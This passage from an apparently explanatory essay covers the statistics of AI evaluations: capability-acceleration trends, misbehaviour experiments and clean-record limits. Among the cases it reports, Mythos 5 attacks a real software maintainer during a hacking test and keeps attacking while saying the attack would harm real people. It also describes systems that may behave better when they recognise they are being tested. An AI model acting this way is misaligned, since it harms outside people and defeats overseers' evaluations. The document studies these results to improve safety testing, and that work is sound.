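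Moss also tried a hyperbolic trend, in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date hardly moved from the analysis's starting assumption, so METR's results contained almost no information about it. Maximum likelihood would still have produced a best-fitting date, and a reader who saw only that date could easily have mistaken it for a finding. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that a hyperbola fitted their 12 horizons poorly, but they fitted it to the horizons themselves, whereas Moss fitted a different curve, a hyperbola in ability, which is closer to the logarithm of the horizon.

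### When the pace changed

Epoch AI fitted a line with one break to its capabilities index, using 17 systems that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. As in Ho and colleagues' analysis, the best-fitting break was in April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Adding the break lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. AICc was also lower with the break, by about 1.6. Chance would produce an improvement this large about 3% of the time if the break date were an ordinary parameter, but the date was found by searching, which changes that figure. These results are fairly good evidence that the pace increased, but the size of the increase is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

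As a check, Epoch AI resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, and the broken line had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. These percentages don't measure the probability that the break is real, because any bend in the original points, even one produced by chance, carries over to the resamples. Each resample also repeats some points, which makes a break easier to fit.

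An online reanalysis of METR's frontier horizons dropped a random fifth of the systems a few thousand times and refitted the trend line each time. A trend with a break usually had a better BIC than one without. Half of the break dates fell between February and May 2024, and 90% fell between the start of 2023 and May 2024. The true uncertainty is wider than these ranges because any two of the samples share most of their systems. Roughly doubling the spread corrects for this when an estimate is well behaved, but a break date is not especially well behaved, so the correction may be less reliable here.

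People use the date of the break to look for a cause, and many attribute the faster pace to reasoning systems, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, in September 2024, after the end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break (March 2023 to August 2024). The break may appear too early because Epoch AI's line must be continuous. If capability jumped when reasoning systems arrived and then grew faster, the new line, extended backward, would meet the old one at an earlier date. With Epoch AI's two slopes, a jump of 3 points in September 2024 would put the apparent break in April 2024.

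#### Eight curves scored on later systems

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allows for such a jump and tests curves by their forecasts, which is a better test than their fit to past data. It compares eight curves. The simplest is one straight line, and another has separate lines for reasoning systems and all others. A third has one break or none, depending on BIC. The other five bend upward, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early systems, scored its forecasts for the following six months, then added the next system and repeated.

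Epoch AI did this for four measures of capability. The separate lines did best overall on its own index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. Reasoning systems started higher than other systems and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves forecast nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate.

These results are more convincing than a comparison of AIC values, because a curve that follows old noise should forecast badly. There are still fewer independent tests than forecasts, since successive forecasts cover many of the same later systems. The separate lines also benefited from hindsight. In the time horizon comparison, the earliest forecasts use only systems released before 2024, when there were no reasoning systems to fit a second line to. By April 2026, it was clear that reasoning systems should be separated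 from the others. The better forecasts from separate lines are strong evidence that the pace changed, but weaker evidence that a forecaster could have predicted the change.

The three measures also cover many of the same systems and focus on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

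A single straight line forecast best on the fourth measure, an index from a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not help much on WeirdML, because systems get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning systems, which limits the power to detect a break in the trend.

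That limit could be serious. Scores on Epoch AI's main index scatter around the broken line by about a third of a year's progress at the old pace. If WeirdML has the same scatter, with five record-setting systems in the year before the change and eight in the 15 months after it, then by a rough calculation a test that fits a separate line to each period would detect a doubling of the pace only about 40% of the time. The WeirdML result is therefore compatible both with no acceleration and with the same acceleration as on the other measures.

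### The plateau hypothesis

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's horizons fit a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to 15 frontier systems:

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-k(d-d_0)}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the ceiling and $d_0$ is the inflection point, after which growth slows. The best fit put $d_0$ at 6 June 2025, already in the past. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

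Much of that advantage comes from the mismatch of scales described earlier. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, both to fit the S-curve and to score the two curves, whereas METR fitted its line by minimising errors in the logarithm. An exponential fitted to the same systems by minimising errors in minutes has a mean squared error of about 85. The S-curve, which has one more parameter, still does better, but the remaining difference is small compared with the measurement error. This exponential misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 20 minutes, and METR's interval for that system runs from 75 to 348 minutes.

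Scoring in minutes also hides how badly the S-curve fits the older systems. The curve implies a horizon of about 15 seconds for the original GPT-4, which METR estimated at five minutes, and less than a thousandth of a second for GPT-2, which METR estimated at about two seconds. These errors hardly affect a score in minutes, but they are very large on the logarithmic scale that METR uses.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a richer model, in which a system's horizon is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability, each with its own S-curve. This model has six parameters and an error of 204, but the error rose to 2,875 when they replaced the S-curves with exponentials. This is strange because METR's two-parameter exponential is a special case of the exponential version and has an error of only 340. The likely reason is that the richer models were fitted to maximise the likelihood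 of individual runs, not the fit in minutes.

The paper acknowledges most of this, including that all the scores come from the data used for fitting, that the new models have more parameters, and that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair. It presents the plateau as a plausible alternative to METR's trend, not as a forecast.

The simple S-curve did make a testable prediction, however, because an S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. Horizons were around 100 minutes in June 2025, so the ceiling was roughly 200 minutes (just over three hours). METR had already estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 systems. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR attributed the estimate's upper limit of more than 20 hours to limited data. The lower limit was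 under two hours, so that system alone could not rule out the ceiling. METR's later estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is much harder to reconcile with it. Reducing that estimate by 60%, the largest correction METR considers possible for errors in human times, would still leave nearly five hours.

Growth could still slow, even though this S-curve failed. Kwa and colleagues had pointed out that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. When horizons reach a tenth of their ceiling, the S-curve is only 10%, or 0.15 doublings, below the exponential it started from. At half the ceiling, the gap is a full doubling. With scatter of about half a doubling, an analyst is unlikely to detect a coming plateau until horizons approach half their ceiling.

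### Trends as evidence about risk

AI developers now use trends like these to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development. A faster pace could leave less time to test each system and prepare safeguards.

The system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 fitted a line to the scores of eight earlier frontier systems on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above it, which Anthropic judged to be within the trend's error. Claude Mythos Preview, announced nine days earlier, scored 5.8 points above it.

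A single system released soon after a change in pace provides little evidence about the new pace. Opus 4.7 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.6. If Anthropic's pace had doubled on the day it released Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 would have been only 2.6 points above the old line. If the scatter around the line is 1 point and the eight earlier systems are evenly spaced, a test at the 5% level requires a gap of about 3.1 points and would detect the doubling about 40% of the time. If the scatter is 2 points, the power falls to 14%. An observed gap of 1.0 point is therefore only weak evidence that the pace didn't change.

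Anthropic estimated that its pace of progress had risen 1.86-fold if the trend broke at Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold if it broke at Opus 4.6. With the later break, the new slope depends on Mythos Preview alone.

#### Google DeepMind's finding of no significant speed-up

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no statistically significant acceleration of its AI research, although its index of 92 tests had risen 30% faster since 1 April than before. The index rose by 0.118 points a month, up from 0.091, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news report.

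The news report does not give the power of the significance test, but the two rates limit how high it could be. If a difference of 0.027 is not significant, the 95% interval around it must extend at least 0.027 in each direction, so it includes an increase of 0.054 points a month, a speed-up of about 59%. The significance test had less than 80% power to detect any speed-up smaller than about 40%. Using 92 tests adds little power because they add no systems to the six months after April.

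Google DeepMind's report also drew on a survey of 12 senior staff. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on similar evidence in its February risk report. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. A survey of 12 senior staff is open to at least some of the same objections.

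The new system, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. By the end of November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, emphasized self-improvement instead, saying it was driving the recent leap in capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). His statement does not contradict the October figures, because a test this weak could easily have missed a moderate speed-up. But a trend line cannot show which explanation is right, since extra computing power and help from AI would bend it in the same way.

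#### METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November, after an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributed most of it to AI.

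The interval also gives a rough idea of the speed-ups the analysis could have detected. If the error is normal on a logarithmic scale, the test had 80% power for a speed-up of about 1.6-fold and 38% power for one of 1.3-fold. The result of 1.9-fold is well above both, so the exaggeration common in low-powered tests should be small. These figures treat October 2025 as a fixed date. If METR chose it because the trend in scores seemed to change then, the interval is too narrow.

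According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public systems alone could be explained by Mythos being a single step up, with no other change in pace. Including unreleased internal systems raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation untenable. A single step and a faster pace are hard to tell apart at first. With Anthropic's earlier figures, a one-time jump of 5.8 points and a doubling of the pace from 13.6 points a year give the same capability level after five months, but differ by almost 8 points after a year. The internal systems extended the record into the period when the two explanations predict different levels.

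Overall, METR put the general speed-up at about twofold, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, which is less precise than its estimate from the index. Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal system, but this figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so METR's criticism of such surveys applies to it.

Outsiders cannot fully check the analysis. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the company's many redactions make checking harder but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. That is a reasonable concern about research methods but a weaker reason to withhold the systems' scores and dates, which another analyst would need to try a different break date or a single step.

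The reports on Google DeepMind and Anthropic have compatible figures, although they seem to conflict. Google DeepMind's interval must reach at least 1.59, and METR's interval for Anthropic starts at 1.5, so the two companies could have sped up by the same amount even though only one result was statistically significant.

Comparing the sizes directly is harder still, because each company uses its own index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. If a point on Anthropic's index became easier to gain at higher scores, steady real improvement would look like acceleration. Fitting the trend to more systems scored on the same index would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

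## Experiments on when AI systems misbehave

To find out when AI systems misbehave, evaluators run several systems through the same scenarios under different conditions, such as with and without an announced observer. They classify each run as misbehaviour or not. The results form a table with a row for each system and a column for each condition, and each cell gives the number of runs with misbehaviour. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any of four systems would sabotage safety research.

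The standard model for such a table is a logistic regression. If $p_{sc}$ is the probability that system $s$ misbehaves under condition $c$, then

$$\ln\frac{p_{sc}}{1-p_{sc}}=\mu+a_s+b_c+g_{sc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the log-odds of misbehaviour for a reference system in a reference condition, $a_s$ is how much more prone to misbehaviour system $s$ is than the reference system, and $b_c$ is the effect of condition $c$ on every system. The interaction, $g_{sc}$, is the additional effect of condition $c$ on system $s$. Setting every $g_{sc}$ to zero gives the additive model, in which a condition multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by the same factor in every system. With the interaction included, each combination of system and condition has its own rate.

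### One system that reacts to one condition

Suppose an evaluator tests five systems under four conditions, with 10 runs of each combination (200 in total), to find where misbehavior is more common. The misbehavior rate is 10% for every combination except one, where it is 50%.

The additive model has 8 parameters (one reference level, four system effects and three condition effects), and the interaction adds $4 \times 3 = 12$ more. A 5% likelihood ratio test includes the interaction if $W$ exceeds 21, AIC if it exceeds 24, and BIC if it exceeds $12\ln 200$, or about 64. AIC was more lenient than the 5% test for one extra parameter, but for 12 it is stricter and acts like a test at the 2% level.

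The expected-counts method gives a noncentrality of only about 4.5. With that value, the chi-square formula gives the 5% test a 22% chance of detecting the reaction and AIC a 13% chance. These figures are somewhat too low, because most cells contain at most two lapses, and such small counts inflate $W$. Even with no interaction, $W$ averages about 15 here instead of the theoretical 12, so the test's real chance is probably closer to a third. BIC practically never detects the reaction. It would need nearly 200 runs per cell to detect it half the time, while the 5% test needs about 39 per cell for 80% power.

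The test is weak because it looks for any of 12 possible departures from the additive model and only one is present. An evaluator who had named the suspect cell in advance could test it alone:

| What the evaluator tests | Noncentrality | Power at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 interaction parameters together | 4.5 | 22% |
| One interaction parameter, for the named cell | 4.5 | 57% |
| The named system in that condition against its other three conditions | 6.7 | 73% |
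| The named cell against the other 190 runs | 9.4 | 86% |

The first two tests have the same noncentrality, so the increase in power from 22% to 57% comes entirely from testing one parameter instead of 12. The third test gains further power by assuming that the system's rate is the same in its other three conditions, and the fourth does so by assuming that all 19 other cells share one rate. The third also tests a slightly different hypothesis, since it would detect a reaction that all five systems had in common. This difference hardly matters when deciding whether to deploy that system.

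Choosing which cell to test after seeing the results does not work, because one will often look bad by chance. If no system reacts to anything, the worst of the 20 cells will still have at least 3 lapses in 10 runs about 77% of the time, and at least 4 about 23% of the time. An evaluator who tests every cell's interaction and divides the 5% significance level by 20 to compensate has only a 19% chance of finding the reaction.

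The evaluator could also use a cruder rule and flag any cell with 5 or more lapses. This works surprisingly well in this example. Chance alone produces such a cell among the 20 only 3% of the time, while the reacting system has at least 5 lapses in its bad cell 62% of the time. But the rule depends on knowing that the ordinary rate is 10%. A system that misbehaved in 30% of runs under every condition would be flagged about half the time, even though it wasn't reacting to anything.

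#### What the additive model reports

When the test doesn't reject the additive model, many evaluators will report its estimates. Fitted to the expected counts, the additive model puts the reacting system's lapse rate under the bad condition at 29% instead of 50%. It shifts the missing lapses elsewhere, raising that system's rate in the other three conditions from 10% to 17% and the other four systems' rates under the bad condition from 10% to 15%. A reader would wrongly conclude that the condition makes every system a little worse and that one system is a little worse than the rest.

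The evaluator may simplify the model further, because a test at the 5% level would detect the additive model's condition effects only about one time in five. If the evaluator drops them, only system effects remain, and a test at that level would detect those only about one time in five as well.

| Model | Parameters | Rate reported for the reacting cell |
|---|---|---|
| A separate rate for every cell | 20 | 50% |
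| Additive | 8 | 29% |
| System effects only | 5 | 20% |
| One rate for everything | 1 | 12% |

Each simplification usually passes a conventional test, but together they make a system that misbehaves in half its runs under a known condition appear to have an unremarkable rate of 12%. The 20-parameter model avoids this bias, but its estimates are noisy because 5 lapses in 10 runs gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 76%. Even a rate of 24% would justify a second experiment.

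### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to compromise a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. The system had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise, which raised the question of whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports a replay designed to answer this. During long tasks, AI systems rely on a summary of their earlier work. The AISI team took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was an outsider and that the system was on the live internet. They then let the system continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation with no internet access. They ran each of ten systems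 25 times at each of nine levels (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 clarifications), for a total of 225 runs per system.

The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

#### What reduction could the replay have missed?

An exact 95% confidence interval for the attack rate, given 25 attacks in 25 runs, extends from 86% to 100%. If the clarifications had lowered the true rate from nearly 100% to 90%, all 25 runs would still have ended in attacks about 7% of the time. If they had lowered it to 80%, this would have happened less than 0.5% of the time. The replay therefore rules out a large reduction but not one of around 10 percentage points.

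Using all nine levels increases statistical power somewhat. If the attack rate had fallen steadily from 95% with no clarifications to 85% with 16, a test for a straight-line trend over the 225 runs would have detected the fall about 36% of the time, while comparing only the two end levels would have detected it 22% of the time. The trend test would have detected a fall from 95% to 75% about 77% of the time.

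This small experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but its null result is still informative. The practical question was whether knowing the truth about the target would stop the attack, and an attack rate of 86% would mean it usually doesn't. The evaluators needed to detect only a big effect, so the sample was large enough.

The scoring could have hidden a different kind of improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues sorted each run into one of five categories but reduced these to two. A run counted as continuing the attack if the system completed a harmful action, attempted one or only prepared for one. If the clarifications had led the system to prepare for harmful actions but no longer attempt them, the attack rate would have stayed the same. A model for ordered categories, which estimates the chance of reaching each successive stage, could have detected this shift.

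A direct prohibition had a much larger effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the system not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The choice of criterion doesn't matter here, since the comparison with 25 of 25 gives $W$ = 50. But the 95% interval for the remaining rate is about 3% to 31%, so the replay shows that the prohibition usually worked, but not how often it would fail.

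#### Answers changed, but behaviour did not

In separate runs, the researchers asked the systems about the situation instead of letting them continue. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and outside the scope of the exercise. The clarifications changed its answers but not its actions, which is an interaction between the number of clarifications and the type of measurement. An additive model fitted to both outcomes would have averaged the two effects and wrongly implied that the clarifications made an attack somewhat less likely.

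Six of the seven systems in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three systems, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Anthropic's own replay suggests that timing matters. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, but in only 13% when it was first warned about harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, evidence that the people were real raised the share of runs in which it stopped from 2% to only 5%. AISI's replay began after the system had taken its first hostile steps, so its null result agrees with Anthropic's second finding.

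Detecting the early warning's effect (83% against 13%) with 80% power takes about eight runs per condition, but detecting the late warning's effect (5% against 2%) takes about 570. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. The early warning's effect was 23 times the late one's in percentage points (70 against 3), but less than four times in log-odds, because the early warning cut the odds of starting about 33-fold and the late one cut the odds of continuing about 2.6-fold. Near 0% or 100%, a large change in the odds can be a tiny change in the rate, which an experiment with 25 runs will not reveal.

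Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that three other systems started the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays without a warning. Mythos 5 thus clearly differed from the others in this incident. But every replay at either organisation began from the same transcript, so the 225 replays count as only one observation of how Mythos 5 behaves in general.

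### Eight systems in a hundred scenarios

To see whether the incident was an isolated case, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a system had failed at a hacking exercise and could go after an outside party instead. They ran each scenario two to five times with each of eight systems. The share of runs in which the system tried to deliver the attack was:

| System | Runs | Attempted delivery |
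|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The evidence for a gap between the first two systems is strong however the analyst counts the sample. Even if all runs of a scenario gave the same result, so that each system had only 100 independent results, the 28-point gap would be about four standard errors.

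For the three Anthropic systems with the lowest rates in the table, the choice of statistical model depends on the criterion. If Opus 5's 1% stands for 5 runs, these systems had 5 lapses in 500 runs, 1 in 300 and 0 in 300. Giving each system its own rate instead of one shared rate adds two parameters and raises $W$ by about 5.1. This is above AIC's threshold of 4, so AIC selects three rates, but it is below the thresholds for the 5% test (6.0) and BIC (14), which keep the shared rate. All three criteria treat the runs as independent, but repeated runs of the same scenario probably aren't, so the case for ranking these systems is weak.

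Opus 4.8's figure is also likely to be an underestimate, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on how much text the system could process before it had used all its turns. A run that ended early without misbehaviour might have shown it later. Survival analysis accounts for this by counting such a run only for the turns it completed.

#### A difference that more runs cannot explain

The three low-scoring Anthropic systems are all newer than Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues decline to attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer systems also recognised much more often that they were being tested for misbehaviour. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs.

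A simple model shows the difficulty. Suppose a system never attacks when it recognises the test, which happens in a share $a$ of runs, and attacks at rate $r$ otherwise. The overall rate is

$$(1-a)\,r$$

A system with an overall rate of 1% may have $r$ = 1% and never recognise the test, or it may have $r$ = 60%, the same as Mythos 5, and recognise the test 98% of the time. Both versions predict the same counts for any number of runs, so, as with failure rates within tasks, the parameter that matters is not identifiable from these data.

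The systems' written reasoning gives some information about $a$, but a system may recognise a test without writing that down. Splitting the runs by whether the reasoning mentions a test is also a problem because the runs in which a system suspects a test may be those with the least realistic scenarios. An evaluator could avoid this by randomly varying how realistic the scenarios are.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate, by contrast, may overstate how often it would attack real targets, because it stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still regard such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also described real targets as simulated.

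### HiBayES

The AISI study reports rates for each system and condition without fitting a model to them, as is common in research on misbehaviour. AISI does have a framework for fitting such models, which *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents as an alternative to t-tests on averaged scores, especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

HiBayES adds levels to the logistic model above. Repeated runs are grouped by item, items by subdomain, and subdomains by domain, and several AI systems usually attempt the same items. Each level has its own effects, which the analyst estimates by partial pooling. According to the paper, the framework can estimate the effects of conditions such as deliberate underperformance and the choice of prompt.

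Applied to the 5-by-4 example, partial pooling would treat the interaction effects as draws from a normal distribution:

$$g_{sc}\sim\text{Normal}(0,\tau^2)$$

This is the additive model if $\tau$ is zero and the 20-parameter model if $\tau$ is very large, so the evaluator no longer has to choose between the two.

The Bayesian approach also works when a cell has no lapses, a case where ordinary logistic regression breaks down. The prior (a distribution describing what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data) keeps the estimates finite. The approach also produces a probability distribution for each rate, which suits decisions that depend on a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues point out that if a developer treats 25% as the level for concern, a point estimate of 24.9% is hardly more reassuring than one of 25.1%. The distribution gives the probability that the true rate exceeds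 25%, which is about 97% after 5 lapses in 10 runs if all rates were equally plausible beforehand.

#### How it compares models

UK AISI's *HiBayES* chooses between statistical models by their predictive accuracy, usually measured with WAIC. It summarises an example using GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, in which systems tended to solve a given task either always or never. A beta-binomial model can produce this pattern because it lets the probability of success vary from task to task, while an ordinary binomial model cannot because it gives all runs in the same group the same probability. The beta-binomial model that included reasoning effort had a better WAIC than both a binomial model with reasoning effort and a null model.

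This comparison is good evidence that success probabilities vary between tasks. To judge whether reasoning effort matters, it is more useful to compare two beta-binomial models, one with effort and one without. Likewise, if a system misbehaves every time in some scenarios and never in others, an analyst should allow for that variation in all the candidate models before testing whether a condition has an effect. Otherwise an apparent effect of the condition may come from a few unusual scenarios.

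The HiBayES paper's rule for comparing two parameters is risky with little data. It treats them as different if their intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent if the intervals overlap completely. Requiring two separate 95% intervals not to overlap is stricter than a 5% test of the difference. With true rates of 10% and 30% and 20 runs per condition, the overlap rule would detect the difference only about 12% of the time, compared with 36% for the test. Complete overlap is weak evidence of equivalence when both intervals are wide. It is better to calculate the posterior distribution of the difference itself, which HiBayES also allows, and to claim equivalence only if nearly all of that distribution lies within a margin too small to matter.

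#### Evidence that it works with few runs

*HiBayES* argues mainly by example. A follow-up paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares hierarchical Bayesian models with ordinary intervals, resampling of items and resampling of whole clusters. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from cluster resampling. This stability is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a prior so strong that the data could hardly move the estimate would produce the most stable results of all. The paper's finding that hierarchical models had lower bias on question-answering benchmarks is more relevant, although those benchmarks have more data than most experiments on misbehaviour.

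Hierarchical models can also help check whether an evaluator stopped collecting data too early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compares estimates from full evaluations of 2,000 trials with estimates from only the trials run before a stopping rule would have ended the evaluation. It pairs the results by item and pools the differences in a hierarchical model. The shortened run is part of the full one, so the two will agree more closely than two separate evaluations would. Agreement therefore shows that stopping early lost little of what this evaluation would have found, but not that a new evaluation would find the same.

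The nearest published case of choosing between separate and pooled effects in a safety study concerns people, not misbehaving AI systems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had AI help with novices who had only the internet, on five tasks. One model estimated a separate effect of AI help for each task, and another partially pooled the effects across tasks. The study fitted both models to task totals and to individual participants' data, then used leave-one-out cross-validation to select the partially pooled model of individual participants.

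That is a sensible choice for predicting how a new participant would do or for estimating the typical effect, but it could hide a single task on which AI help is unusually dangerous, just as it could hide an AI system with an unusual slope. The study also recorded the furthest step each participant reached and fitted a separate model for ordered categories to each task. This keeps information that a count of successes would lose. The same approach would suit AISI's 100 scenarios, where systems typically moved through five increasingly serious stages.

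### When the prior decides the answer

The standard objection to Bayesian methods in small samples is that the prior determines the result. The 5-by-4 example shows that this can happen. Suppose the evaluator knows that the ordinary rate is 10% and observes misbehaviour in half of the runs in one cell. The most plausible rate for that cell depends on $\tau$, the size of interaction that the evaluator expected beforehand:

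| Expected size of interactions ($\tau$, in log-odds) | Estimate after 5 lapses in 10 runs | Estimate after 50 lapses in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 42% |
| 1 | 34% | 48% |
| 2 | 45% | 49% |

With 10 runs, the evaluator can get almost any estimate between 10% and 50% by choosing the prior. With 100 runs, the three wider priors give nearly the same estimate. The choice of prior affects decisions just as much. The probability that the true rate exceeds 25% is 97% with a uniform prior on the rate, but only about 22% with $\tau$ = 0.5.

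Luettgau and colleagues accept that the prior gives the analyst an extra choice, but they reply that it states the analyst's assumptions openly and that conventional methods make assumptions too. Maximum likelihood, they argue, amounts to assuming a uniform prior. This is a persuasive defence against the charge that using a prior introduces a special bias. The additive model sets $\tau = 0$, a far stronger assumption than any in the table, and evaluators routinely adopt it after a non-significant test without calling it a prior.

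But disclosing a prior does not make it right, and a reader who learns that $\tau$ was 0.5 still doesn't know whether the cell is dangerous. Estimating $\tau$ from the data helps when there are many similar effects, but it would mislead here because 19 of the 20 cells show no reaction. One effect of 2.2 log-odds among 20 cells gives a root mean square of about 0.5, so the estimated $\tau$ would probably be small, and the model would attribute most of the dangerous cell's effect to noise.

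The problem here is more the prior's shape than its width. A normal prior implies many small interactions and almost no large ones, whereas an evaluator looking for hidden triggers usually expects most conditions to have no effect and a few to have large effects. Suppose instead that each cell has a 95% prior probability of having the ordinary 10% rate and a 5% probability of having some other rate, with all values equally likely. After 5 lapses in 10 runs, the probability that the cell is one of the exceptions is about 76%, and its estimated rate is about 40%. This prior also implies about one reaction among 20 cells, yet the estimate is twice that from the normal prior with $\tau$ = 0.5.

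Some evaluators prefer not to choose a prior. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* uses conventional statistics in its software for small evaluations, though it acknowledges that one of its own recommended intervals is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. The two approaches usually give similar intervals for a single rate, but analysing a table of systems and conditions requires some assumption about how they interact. An evaluator can at least repeat the analysis with several reasonable priors, including one that allows for rare large effects. If the conclusion about a cell depends on the prior, 10 runs were too few to settle it, and the next runs should go to that cell.

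## Reports that a danger is absent

When an AI system fails a dangerous task in all 20 attempts, an evaluator may well report that it lacks the capability. This is the simplest possible model, because it fixes the success rate at zero and has no parameters to estimate. A richer model allows any success rate, but its best-fitting rate after 20 failures is also zero, so the two models fit equally well. An evaluator using a likelihood ratio test, AIC or BIC will therefore keep the "no capability" model, whether the system failed 5 times or 5,000. A report that AI help has "no effect" on what people can do also uses the simplest model, with the effect fixed at zero, and a test with low power will usually fail to reject it.

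Developers rely on such results when deciding whether to release a system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practices at leading AI companies, describes the usual arguments. For example, a developer may argue that the risk is low because the system lacks a skill that experts consider essential to an attack, or because novices who act out part of the attack do no better with the system than without it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

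### What a clean record rules out

If the true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit $U$ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad U = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If the true rate were any higher, the evaluator would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

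| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of this record if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost zero |

After 20 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be one in eight. Even an upper limit of 0.1% may not be reassuring if the system is widely used, because a million attempts at that rate would produce a thousand successes.

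*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same formula for the false alarms of a program that detects AI-written text, and points out several ways to misuse it. The 95% confidence level describes how often the procedure gives a correct limit over many audits, not the probability that this system's rate is below the limit. The evaluator must also fix the number of attempts in advance. Suppose a developer needs 59 failed attempts in a row to show that a rate is below 5%. A system with a true rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance of passing, but if the developer repeats the test up to five times and reports only a clean result, the chance rises to 22%.

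The formula also fails when prompts share an origin, because their results are not independent. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the attack in 500 runs across AISI's 100 hacking scenarios. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.6% if all 500 runs are independent, but 3.0% if only the 100 scenarios are.

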